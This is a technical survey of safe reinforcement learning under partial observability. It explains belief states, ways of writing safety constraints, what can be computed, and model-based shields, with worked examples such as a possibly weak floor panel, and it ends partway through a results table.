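# Safe reinforcement learning under partial observability with states labelled safe or unsafe

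## Background on hidden states, beliefs and unsafe states

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain states, such as those that damage a robot or hurt someone nearby. Some methods do this with a model of the environment that an engineer wrote beforehand. Others have no such model and learn about danger only from a label, "safe" or "unsafe", on each state the agent visits in training.

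Staying safe is harder when the agent cannot see the full state, because a safe situation and a dangerous one can look the same to it. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, give the example of switching on a light, which is useful and harmless in most rooms but disastrous in one with a gas leak. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that a single frame from a robot's camera may not show whether an object is behind an obstacle or whether the robot has already been down a corridor.

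Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, traces partial observability to two sources. Sensors have limited reach, so several states produce the same reading, and sensors are noisy, so one state produces different readings at different times. Roboticists call the result perceptual aliasing, where places that look alike require different actions.

### States, observations and histories

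A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, the agent picks an action a and receives the reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events. This is called the Markov property. It means that an agent that sees the state needs no memory, so its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, can be a map from states to actions.

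The agent's objective is the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. A discount below 1 gives later rewards less weight and keeps the sum finite over an endless run. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) also interpret this objective as the expected total reward of a run that has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step.

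A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent never observes the state directly. It adds a set of observations Ω and an observation function O, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent observes o after action a has led to state s′. Some definitions let the observation depend on the state alone, which Spaan notes is just as general because the state can include the last action. Rewards, transitions and whether the agent is safe still depend on the hidden state.

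The agent does have its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, and so on up to the latest observation). In general, the best policy in a POMDP depends on this whole history. This is awkward because the history grows at every step and the number of possible histories multiplies. The classical solution is to compress the history into a probability distribution.

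### Belief and belief support

The belief b gives, for each state s, the probability b(s) that the environment is in s, given all past observations and actions. Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and observes o. Bayes' rule then yields the new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum over s gives the probability that the action led to s′, before the agent takes the observation into account. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely and less to the others. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of seeing o, only rescales the new probabilities so that they add up to 1.

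Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief update with four squares in a row, the third of which is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival. The other squares look identical. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of squares 1, 2 and 4, and moves east. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Before the agent observes its new square, the probabilities are therefore 0.067 for square 1, 0.3 for square 2, 0.333 for the goal and 0.3 for square 4. The agent does not see the goal, so the goal's probability becomes zero and the others are rescaled to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the agent assigns probability 0.736 to square 4, so it has learned a good deal about its position even though the non-goal squares look identical.

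The belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, so an agent that has computed it correctly would gain nothing from remembering the past in more detail. A policy can therefore map beliefs to actions, and the POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs. The probability that the agent is currently in an unsafe state is the sum of b(s) over the unsafe states.

The belief update requires T and O, which a learning agent usually does not know. Even when both are known, the beliefs form a continuous, infinite space, and Carr and colleagues note that finding the best policy over an unlimited horizon is in general undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves every case.

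The belief support B is the set of states to which the belief gives more than zero probability, so it is a coarser summary than the belief itself. After action a and observation o, the new support contains every state s′ that the agent could have reached from some state s in B (T(s, a, s′) > 0) and that could have produced o (O(s′, a, o) > 0). Computing it requires knowing only which transitions and observations are possible, not their probabilities. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) tracks the set of states that the agent may be in after a run that has stayed safe so far, and represents that set as a logical formula instead of listing its members.

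Summarizing a belief by its support loses no information needed to avoid bad states with certainty. Carr and colleagues build on a theorem that if one belief permits a policy with zero risk, every belief with the same support does too. But the support is unsuitable if the designers will accept a small risk, because it doesn't distinguish a one-in-a-thousand possibility from an even chance.

### A floor panel that may be weak

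For example, an agent stands before a floor panel that is weak with probability 0.1 and otherwise sound. Its sensor reports "weak" or "sound" and is right 80% of the time in either case. The agent can read the sensor up to three times without losing reward, and the errors are independent across readings. It then crosses or stays. Crossing a sound panel earns a reward of 10, staying earns 0, and crossing a weak panel is a violation, meaning a visit to an unsafe state. There is no discounting.

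As a POMDP this has two hidden conditions that matter, weak and sound, and reading the sensor changes neither of them. The transition part of the update therefore drops out and only the observation part remains. After one "sound" reading, the probability that the panel is weak is

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.02 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 2.7%.

Working with odds is quicker. The odds that the panel is weak start at 1 to 9. Each "sound" reading divides those odds by four, since 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and each "weak" reading multiplies them by four.

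| Readings so far | Odds, weak to sound | Risk in crossing | How often these readings occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 : 9 | 10% | always |
| one "sound" | 1 : 36 | 2.7% | 74% |
| two "sound" | 1 : 144 | 0.69% | 58% |
| three "sound" | 1 : 576 | 0.17% | 46% |
| one "weak" | 4 : 9 | 31% | 26% |

Opposite readings cancel, so a "weak" followed by a "sound" puts the risk back at 10%. Memory matters because an agent that remembers only its last reading cannot tell apart histories that carry different risks. Suppose the agent has used all three readings and the last was "sound". If the first two were also "sound", the risk is 0.17%. If they disagreed, it is 2.7%, and if both were "weak", it is 31%.

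Even three "sound" readings, the best possible result, leave roughly a 1 in 577 chance that the panel gives way. The readings never change the belief support, which always contains both "weak" and "sound", so an agent allowed no risk would have to stay put every time.

The example also shows that maximizing reward does not make an agent cautious unless the problem also penalizes or forbids violations. If crossing a weak panel earned nothing, crossing would never be worse than staying, and an agent maximizing reward would cross without using the sensor, for an expected reward of 9.

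The floor panel example resembles the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use to show what POMDP policies look like. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it. Listening gives a reward of −1 and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. Opening the tiger's door gives −100, and opening the other door gives +10. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent needs a lead of five. The tiger problem sets the penalty for an accident in advance, while the floor panel example leaves it open because safe reinforcement learning methods differ in how they treat a violation.

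### Unsafe states and three families of methods

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) assumes a function that labels the hidden state "safe" or "unsafe" at each time step, according to whether the state violates a given safety specification. For the floor panel, the label is "unsafe" once the agent has stepped onto a weak panel and "safe" in every other state.

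Carr and colleagues divide safe reinforcement learning methods into those that change the reward, those that add a separate cost and those that block actions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a study of safety and accountability in autonomous systems, describes much the same groups.

Changing the reward means subtracting a penalty whenever the agent does what its designers want it to avoid. Any ordinary learning algorithm can then train the agent. The penalty is hard to choose because it implicitly determines how much risk is acceptable. In the tiger problem, the agent receives 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. With one move left, it prefers opening a door to listening when 10(1 − p) − 100p > −1, where p is the probability that the tiger is behind that door. This holds when p is below 10%, so the three rewards together set a 10% risk limit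 that no one explicitly specified.

Methods with a separate cost record violations separately from the task reward and have the agent maximise reward subject to a limit on the cost. The most common limit is a cap on the expected total cost. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) favour this separation in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, arguing that it is hard to balance task and safety correctly in a single number. The designers instead set the limit they want, and the algorithm finds how much weight to give the cost relative to the reward.

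A shield is a component that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. It can sit before the agent and offer only the permitted actions, or sit after it and replace a bad choice with a safe one. An agent that learns from penalties or costs must usually commit violations to learn what they are, whereas a shield can prevent even the first one. To do that, it needs information about the danger in advance. For the shield that Carr and colleagues use, this information comes from a partial model of the environment, which lists the possible transitions.

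All three families of methods can use safety labels. The labels can trigger a penalty, count as a cost of 0 or 1, or provide examples to train a shield to predict danger.

### Learned stand-ins for the belief

Methods in every family have to handle the hidden state, and without T and O they cannot compute the belief. One substitute that takes little computation is a window of recent observations and actions. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) treats each window as a state. It builds on an earlier proof that the error shrinks as the window grows, provided that old observations lose their influence on the belief. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) also uses a compact summary of recent history, from which it directly estimates the probability that a given action will soon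 lead to a violation. In the floor panel example, a window of three readings would lose nothing, but a window that short could leave out a gas leak that the agent smelled an hour ago.

The more ambitious substitute for a belief is a world model, a neural network that learns from experience to predict how the environment responds to actions. A well-known example is Dreamer, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, tested on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. At each step, one part of Dreamer's network updates a memory of past inputs and actions, and another part combines that memory with the current input, such as a camera image. Together they produce the latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the observations so far. From the latent state the network predicts the reward, whether the episode will continue,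 and the input itself, and it learns by comparing these predictions with what happened. It also learns to predict the next latent state before the next input arrives. This lets it simulate sequences without the environment, and Dreamer trains its policy entirely on these simulations. The latent state is used in place of a belief, but the two are not interchangeable. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, explains that an exact belief, together with a known model, is enough both to predict observations and to choose the best action, whereas a learned latent state may predict observations well and still omit a distinction on which the right action depends. The latent state also has no entry that stands for "the panel is weak", so a method that needs the risk must train a further network to estimate it from the latent state. In the label-only setting,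 the safety labels are the only training signal for that network.

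## Ways to write a safety constraint when the state is hidden

Safety labels mark which states are violations but don't specify how much risk of a violation is acceptable. Designers must choose a maximum probability of violation, the period it covers, and whether to assess it once at the start of a run or again after every observation. This timing matters a great deal when the state is hidden, because each observation changes the agent's risk. For the floor panel, the constraints in use range from one that always forbids crossing to one that sometimes allows it at a 31% risk.

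### Avoiding violations with probability 1

The strictest constraint allows no risk at all. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, express it with two sets of states: AVOID, which the agent must never enter, and REACH, which it must eventually enter. A policy π is winning from belief b if

P^π(AVOID | b) = 0 and P^π(REACH | b) = 1,

where P^π(X | b) is the probability that an agent following π from b ever enters the set X. A belief is winning if some policy wins from it. Mathematicians say "almost surely" for "with probability 1", so this is an almost-sure reach-avoid specification. Designers can also drop the goal and keep only the AVOID condition.

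For the floor panel, AVOID contains the state in which the agent has stepped onto a weak panel. If there is no goal, the agent wins only by staying put for ever, since no reading rules out a weak panel. If REACH contains the far side of the panel, no policy wins. A more accurate sensor would help only if a weak panel could never produce the reading "sound". A single "sound" would then remove "weak" from the support, and the agent could cross.

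Only the support matters here because of how the probabilities add up. The chance of entering AVOID from a belief is an average over the states in it:

P^π(AVOID | b) = Σₛ b(s) × P^π(AVOID | s)

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is zero only if every state with b(s) > 0 has zero probability of leading to AVOID. It makes no difference whether b(s) is 0.9 or 0.0001. Likewise, the average probability of reaching REACH is 1 only if that probability is 1 from every state with b(s) > 0.

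The sizes of the transition probabilities don't matter either. A door that opens on half of all attempts and a door that opens on one attempt in a thousand will both eventually open with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying. Junges and colleagues note that a probability-1 guarantee is weaker than one that covers every possible run, since an endless series of failed attempts is possible but has probability zero.

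Engineers can replace the infinite space of beliefs with a finite MDP whose states are belief supports. A support is unsafe if it contains at least one AVOID state, and is a goal only if all its states are in REACH. The winning supports form the winning region, from which they can compute a shield. The difficulty is that n states can produce up to 2ⁿ − 1 supports.

A support can be losing even when the agent could win from each state in it if it knew which state it was in. In the tiger problem, an agent that knows where the tiger is can open the other door, but if it starts out unsure, no amount of listening makes either door certain to be safe.

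Supports are also too coarse for weaker questions, such as whether the agent has any chance of staying safe for ever. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) gives an example with three safe states that look alike and one unsafe state. From state 0 the environment can move to state 1, which can lead to the unsafe state, or to state 2, where it remains for ever, so the run has some chance of staying safe. But from the support {1, 2}, the next support is either {1, 2} again or the unsafe state. Treating each step as an independent draw between these two outcomes, with fixed probabilities, would lead to the wrong conclusion that the run eventually reaches the unsafe state with probability 1.

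### Bounded safety

Bounded safety covers only the next n steps and tolerates a small probability Δ of a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it in probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about how likely a sequence of states is to have some property. A state s satisfies bounded safety if

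s ⊨ P≥1−Δ (□≤n Ψ)

Ψ is a formula that is true or false in each state, such as "there is no collision, and if the light is red the car has stopped". The safety label records whether Ψ holds. The constraint requires that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, Ψ holds now and at each of the next n steps. Goodall and Belardinelli accept a Δ above zero because strict enforcement can make an agent too cautious to make progress during training.

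This definition applies to a known state and a fixed policy. If the state is hidden, the natural extension is to average over the belief b. The agent then needs Σₛ b(s) μ(s) ≥ 1 − Δ, where μ(s) is the probability of n safe steps from s. For a policy that crosses the panel at once, μ is 0 if the panel is weak and 1 if it is sound. With Δ = 0.03, crossing satisfies the constraint after one "sound" reading, when the average is 97.3%, but not after one "weak" reading, when it is 69%.

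The choice of n matters as much as Δ. A policy that reads the sensor once and then crosses regardless of the reading satisfies the constraint when n = 1, because the agent can fall only at the second step. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate the same problem with a robot that looks two squares ahead. It can avoid a nearby vat of acid, but it cannot tell that a conveyor belt leads to another vat further on. Once the robot is on the belt, the violation is inevitable, although the state is still labelled safe.

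A limit on the risk over the next n steps still allows risk to accumulate over the whole run. If each window of n steps has an independent 3% risk of a violation, a run of 100 windows includes at least one with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. An agent that isn't given a model can learn one and sample futures from it to estimate the risk in each window.

### A budget for the whole run

The constrained POMDP covers the whole run. It adds a cost function C and a budget ĉ, and asks for the policy that solves

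maximise E_π[Σₜ γᵗ R(bₜ, aₜ) | b₀] subject to E_π[Σₜ γᵗ C(bₜ, aₜ) | b₀] ≤ ĉ,

where b₀ is the initial belief, and R(b, a) and C(b, a) are the reward and cost of action a averaged over the states in b. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* uses the same objective, with policies that may depend on the entire history. If the cost is 1 at a violation and 0 otherwise, the budget limits the expected number of violations, with later ones discounted.

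Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent*, compared limiting cost with a budget to penalising it in the reward. Their agent starts in the dark, unsure of its position, and has to stop near a target. It can locate itself by moving to a lit area, but a cliff lies just beyond the light. With a cost budget of 0.1, their planner's average cost was 0.09. It also earned more reward at that cost than an ordinary planner did with any of the penalty weights they tried, or any mixture of them. The comparison used a single small test problem, and the planner is guaranteed to stay within the budget only in the limit of infinite search.

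A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation instead of the expected cost. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived how to compute this probability, called the execution risk, for a POMDP. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, write the constraint as

P_π[(sₜ, aₜ) ∈ F for some t | b₀] ≤ Δ,

where F is the set of state-action pairs that count as failures. They argue that people find this kind of limit easy to set, because industries such as aviation already state their requirements as failure probabilities.

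An expected-cost constraint and a chance constraint differ when a run can contain several violations. An expected cost of 0.03 could mean one violation in 3% of runs, or thirty violations in one run out of a thousand. A chance constraint treats a run with thirty violations the same as a run with one. Discounting is another difference, because with γ = 0.99 a violation at step 300 adds only 0.05 to the discounted cost.

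Neither constraint measures how bad a violation is if the cost is always 0 or 1. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) proposes a graded cost and uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. In a collision problem, CVaR could reflect how far a robot is likely to penetrate an obstacle. A binary safety label doesn't record how severe a violation is, so it can support a chance constraint but not a measure of severity.

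For the floor panel, a run contains at most one violation and there is no discounting, so expected cost equals the probability of a violation. Suppose the agent may read the sensor once and has a budget of 0.03. Always crossing after "sound" uses 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of the budget, which is the probability that the panel is weak and the sensor misses it. Always crossing after "weak" would use another 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, but only 0.01 remains. The best policy therefore always crosses after "sound" and crosses after "weak" with probability 0.01 / 0.08 = 0.125. Each crossing after "weak" has a 31% risk of falling.

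This policy meets the constraint exactly, but the agent sometimes steps onto a panel that its sensor has just reported as weak. The constraint allows this only because it averages the risk over all the readings the agent could have received, including better ones. More readings make the problem worse. With three readings, crossing whenever at least two are "sound" uses only 0.0104 of the budget, leaving 0.0196. The agent can then also cross about half the time after one "sound" and two "weak" readings, when the risk is again 31%. It takes a 31% risk in about 6% of all runs, compared with about 3% with a single reading.

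### Limits that apply after every history

The best policy for a constrained POMDP can choose an action whose expected cost, given the latest observation, exceeds the budget, even when a safer action is available. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, call this "stochastic self-destruction" and argue that it comes from the constrained POMDP itself, not from any particular algorithm. In their example, a rover must pass through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward, but it has a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks causes wheel damage with a cost of 10. The budget is 5, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. The expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8 if the sensor reports rocks and falls to 2 if it reports none. The two reports are equally likely, so always taking tunnel A has an expected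 cost of exactly 5, which meets the constraint. The best policy therefore takes tunnel A even after a report of rocks, when tunnel B would keep the rover within its budget.

Ho and colleagues trace the problem to a dependence between branches that should be separate. Whether the rover may enter tunnel A after a report of rocks depends on how much of the constraint's allowance it would have used had the report been of no rocks. Dynamic programming, the standard way to solve POMDPs, chooses the best decision in each branch independently, so it does not work here. In *Vulcan*, Ayton and Williams (2018) describe the same difficulty for chance constraints in fully observed problems, where the best action in a state depends on the probability of failure elsewhere in the policy.

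The dependence also makes plans unreliable. A rover that replans after a report of rocks, with its budget of 5 intact, will choose tunnel B, so its original plan was based on a wrong prediction of what it would do later. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) makes this criticism of planners that apply a cost constraint only from the initial belief.

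The recursively constrained POMDP keeps the same budget but requires the policy to respect it after every history hₜ that can occur:

W(hₜ) + γᵗ V_C^π(bₜ) ≤ ĉ

W(hₜ) is the expected cost of the actions so far, with each action's cost computed from the agent's belief when it acted. V_C^π(bₜ) is the expected cost still to come. Equivalently, the agent can track a remaining budget d, which starts at ĉ and becomes (d − C(bₜ, aₜ)) ÷ γ after each action. Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2023) update their robots' budgets by the same rule in *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning*.

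With a budget of 0.03, this constraint allows the agent to cross the floor panel after one "sound" reading, when the expected cost is 0.027, but not after a "weak" reading, when it is 0.31. The agent cannot satisfy the constraint by crossing only occasionally, because any history in which it crosses includes the full expected cost of that action. For the same reason, Ho and colleagues can prove that if any policy meets the recursive constraint, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. An ordinary constrained POMDP may have no deterministic optimal policy.

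Ho and colleagues tested ARCS, their algorithm for the recursive problem, against several algorithms for the ordinary constrained POMDP, including CGCP, which finds nearly optimal policies. The table shows the average reward of each and how often CGCP broke the recursive limit, which ARCS never broke.

| Problem | CGCP reward | CGCP runs over the recursive limit | ARCS reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 | 51% | 10.00 |
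| Tiger with a cost budget | −1.69 | 75% | −5.75 |
| RockSample, 7 rocks | 11.98 | 41% | 11.77 |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 10.78 | 36% | 6.61 |
| Tunnels | 1.61 | 50% | 1.03 |

RockSample is a standard test in which a rover decides which rocks to sample. A run over the limit is one in which the expected cost exceeded the remaining budget, which is not the same as an accident. ARCS never exceeded the limit, as expected from its design, but policies that were close to optimal for the ordinary problem exceeded it in a third to three quarters of runs. Replanning at each step did not reliably prevent this, as CGCP still exceeded the limit in 31% of runs in Tunnels.

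The loss in reward ranged from 2% to 39% on the two RockSample problems. Some of this loss comes from ARCS searching large problems less efficiently than a standard POMDP solver, rather than from caution. When Ho and colleagues raised the budget so high that it no longer mattered, ARCS guaranteed a reward of only 14.9 on the seven-rock problem within five minutes, while a standard solver guaranteed 23.9. ARCS may also fail to finish.

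In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) also apply a limit after every history, but they count only future costs. Their constraint is V_C^π(h) ≤ θ(s), where θ(s) is a threshold for the current state s. They argue that a robot that has just reached a crowded area should meet the same standard as one that starts there. Their model assumes the agent sees the state, but the same rule can apply to the floor panel if the threshold is 0.03 after every history of readings. The agent may then cross after "weak" with probability 0.03 ÷ 0.31, or just under 10%, because the limit applies before the agent makes its random choice.

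| Constraint, with one reading and a limit of 0.03 where risk is allowed | Crosses after "sound" | Crosses after "weak" | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | never | never | 0 |
| Expected cost from the initial belief | always | 12.5% of the time | 7.43 |
| Expected future cost after every history | always | 9.8% of the time | 7.38 |
| Recursive constraint | always | never | 7.20 |

Past costs matter more when there are several panels. Under the recursive constraint, crossing one panel after a "sound" reading leaves a budget of only 0.003, so the agent is not allowed to take the same risk again, even if the panel held. If only future costs count, an agent that does not know what lies ahead can cross panel after panel at a 2.7% risk each. After ten panels, its chance of having fallen is 24%. A designer who wants to limit the risk of a whole mission therefore needs a budget that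 includes past risks.

Another approach sets one limit on the belief and a second on how often the belief may break it. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, object that an ordinary chance constraint averages over everything the agent might observe. They propose

P(P(safe | bᵢ) ≥ δ at every step i of the plan) ≥ 1 − ε

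With δ = 0.97, each belief in the plan must give at least a 97% probability of being safe, and ε is the largest share of possible futures in which this is allowed to fail. Suppose an agent reads the sensor once and then crosses whatever the reading. The condition holds after "sound" and fails after "weak", which occurs 26% of the time, so any ε below 0.26 rules this policy out. The belief being checked is the one just after the agent steps onto the panel, before it observes whether the panel holds. Zhitnikov and Indelman later added constraints on beliefs of this kind.

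A limit that applies after every history is sometimes impossible to satisfy. Suppose the agent is already standing on a panel when its sensor reports that the panel is weak, and stepping back is as dangerous as going on. No policy can then meet a 3% limit. If the limit must hold after every possible history, the agent must never step onto the panel, however unlikely the bad reading is. Moss and colleagues instead let their planner adjust the threshold at each belief, so that it can still choose an action when the original limit is too strict, but the limit it applies may then differ from the one the designers chose.

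### What can be computed

The strictest constraint, avoiding the unsafe states with probability 1, is the easiest to check over an unlimited horizon. Chatterjee and colleagues show that deciding whether a policy can satisfy it is EXPTIME-complete, so an algorithm can always find the answer, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Carr and colleagues note that the same holds for reach-avoid specifications. The policy may also need an exponential amount of memory. If the agent sees the state, the problem takes only polynomial time.

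Once the designers accept some risk, the problem becomes undecidable, like finding the policy with the highest reward. No algorithm can compute or even approximate the highest achievable probability of staying safe for every POMDP. Almost-sure avoidance is decidable because it depends only on the belief's support, the set of states with nonzero probability, and there are finitely many supports. A 3% limit on the chance of reaching an unsafe state depends on the exact probabilities in infinitely many possible beliefs.

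A finite horizon restores decidability, because an algorithm can in principle check every history. But with four actions and ten observations, there are about 10¹⁶ histories of ten steps, so in practice planners have to sample or approximate.

Limits that apply after every history can be hard to handle even when the agent sees the state. Gan and Mandal give an example in which a run starts in state 1 or state 2, with equal probability, and then moves to state 3. One action in state 3 earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. The threshold allows no future cost from state 1 but a cost of 1 from state 2. A policy that depends only on the current state must never take that action, because it behaves the same way in state 3 wherever the run began. A policy with memory can take the action in runs that started in state 2.

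Finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. Allowing memory makes the problem easier, and a nearly optimal policy can then be found in polynomial time, with small violations of the cost limits. The algorithm that does this stores a target for the reward and cost still to come, rather than the whole history, and updates the target at each step. It requires a finite set of states, so it does not extend directly to the infinite space of beliefs.

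Some POMDPs are easier to solve because the environment occasionally reveals the state. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) studies problems in which the agent has some chance of learning exactly which state it is in each time it visits one. For these problems, an algorithm can approximate in exponential time the highest probability of reaching a goal, a task that is undecidable for POMDPs in general. A safety label reveals only whether a state is unsafe, so labels do not usually put a problem in this class.

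## Shields computed from a given model of the environment

A shield enforces a safety constraint one action at a time. Whether an action is safe depends on everything that might follow it, and the classical approach computes this before training, from a model of the environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, took the idea from research on verifying control software and adapted it to reinforcement learning. Their shield can observe everything that matters for safety. Carr and colleagues extended the approach to hidden states, and later shields for POMDPs build on their version.

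### Solving a safety game

Computing a shield requires a specification of what must never happen and an abstract model of how the environment can behave. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent controls the inlet valve and tries to save energy. Under the specification, the tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The abstract model contains only what matters for these rules: each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. It leaves out the heater, whose energy use the agent has to learn from experience.

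A program turns the specification into an automaton, a machine that follows the run and moves to an error state as soon as the run breaks a rule. It then combines the automaton with the abstract model to form a safety game, which has 602 states for the tank. One player, the environment, may do anything the model permits. The other player, the controller, chooses the valve settings and wins if the game never reaches the error state. The game has no probabilities, so the controller must be ready for the worst case at every step.

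Solving the game means finding the winning region, the states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a backward search. The algorithm starts with the set of unsafe states. It adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can move into the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. The remaining states form the winning region. The search therefore finds inevitable violations as well as immediate ones, and its running time grows linearly with the size of the game.

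The shield is then a table that lists, for each state in the winning region, the actions that keep the game in that region whatever the environment does next. Above 93 litres, the tank's shield blocks opening the valve, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres. Below 4 litres, the valve must be open, because three seconds with it closed could drain 3 litres.

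Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield never permits a violation and blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation that the agent could no longer rule out. Both results hold only if the environment fits the model. If the environment does something that the model excludes, the controller wins the game by definition, so the shield is not designed to handle that case.

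### Before or after the agent chooses

Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield preemptive if it limits the agent's choices beforehand and post-posed if it corrects them afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues call these approaches pre-shielding and post-shielding.

Pre-shielding requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, and even with an already trained policy, but it leaves unclear which action should receive the reward. Suppose the agent proposes to open the valve and the shield closes it instead. The designers can penalise the proposal, which teaches the agent, without any violation, that it was unsafe. Or they can credit the proposal with the reward that the replacement earned, but then the agent has no reason to stop proposing it. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, since even penalties don't guarantee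 that the final policy avoids unsafe actions. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action that the shield executed.

The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield picks the first safe one. In one of the grid worlds that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for refused ones found the best route. All the shield computation times they report are two seconds or less. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all four test domains.

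### Tracking the belief support

Carr and colleagues base the shield on the belief support, the set of states the environment could currently be in, because the shield cannot look up a hidden state in a table. A state estimator updates this set after every action and observation, using only the graph of possible transitions and observations.

The shield is a permissive policy ν, which assigns to each support B a set of allowed actions ν(B) instead of a single action. If B is a winning support and a is in ν(B), then the new support B′ must also be winning for every observation z that can follow a, however unlikely z is.

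For example, suppose the floor panel's sensor never reports "sound" when the panel is weak. An avoid-only shield then lets the agent read the sensor or stay where it is, but blocks it from crossing until the first "sound" reading.

Computing the winning region is the hard part because there can be so many supports. Carr and colleagues use the method of Junges and colleagues, which relies on a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true. It computes winning policies incrementally and can handle POMDPs with billions of belief supports. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023), which adds such a shield to a planner, stores only the winning region rather than a full table of allowed actions. When the planner considers an action, the shield computes the supports that could result and checks that they all lie in the region.

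Two theorems describe what the shield guarantees when its model is right. For an avoid-only specification, every policy that keeps to the allowed actions has zero probability of entering an AVOID state, but this shield may eventually block every action. A shield for a reach-avoid specification also keeps the agent out of dead ends, from which it could no longer reach the goal. The shield cannot push the agent towards the goal, but an agent that keeps trying every allowed action will reach the goal with probability 1. The theorem does not bound how long this takes.

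Two further theorems specify how accurate the model has to be. Let P be the true transition function and P′ the one in the model. A reach-avoid shield requires that, for all states s and s′ and every action a,

P(s′ | s, a) > 0 if and only if P′(s′ | s, a) > 0.

The model must contain exactly the transitions that can really happen, though their probabilities may be wrong. An avoid-only shield needs just one direction:

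if P(s′ | s, a) > 0, then P′(s′ | s, a) > 0.

Here the model must contain every true transition but may also contain others. Extra transitions do not compromise avoidance, because they only add outcomes that the shield must guard against, but they can make a reach-avoid shield fail. For example, if the model includes a transition that opens a door which is actually welded shut, the shield may let the agent into a room whose only route to the goal is through that door, and the agent will never reach the goal.

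### Effects on learning

Carr and colleagues tested their shield in six grid environments with five learning algorithms: DQN, DDQN, PPO, discrete SAC and REINFORCE. In Obstacle, the agent has to leave a maze with traps. It doesn't know where it started or how far each move takes it, and it observes only whether it is on a trap or at the exit. In Refuel, a rover crosses a grid with noisy readings of its position and battery level. In Evade and Avoid, the agent has to get past moving robots, and in Intercept it has to catch one. Rocks is a variant of RockSample. The models have between 37 and 5,976 states, and each shield took between 2 and 167 seconds to compute.

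The table gives the violations of REINFORCE agents over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six environments. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
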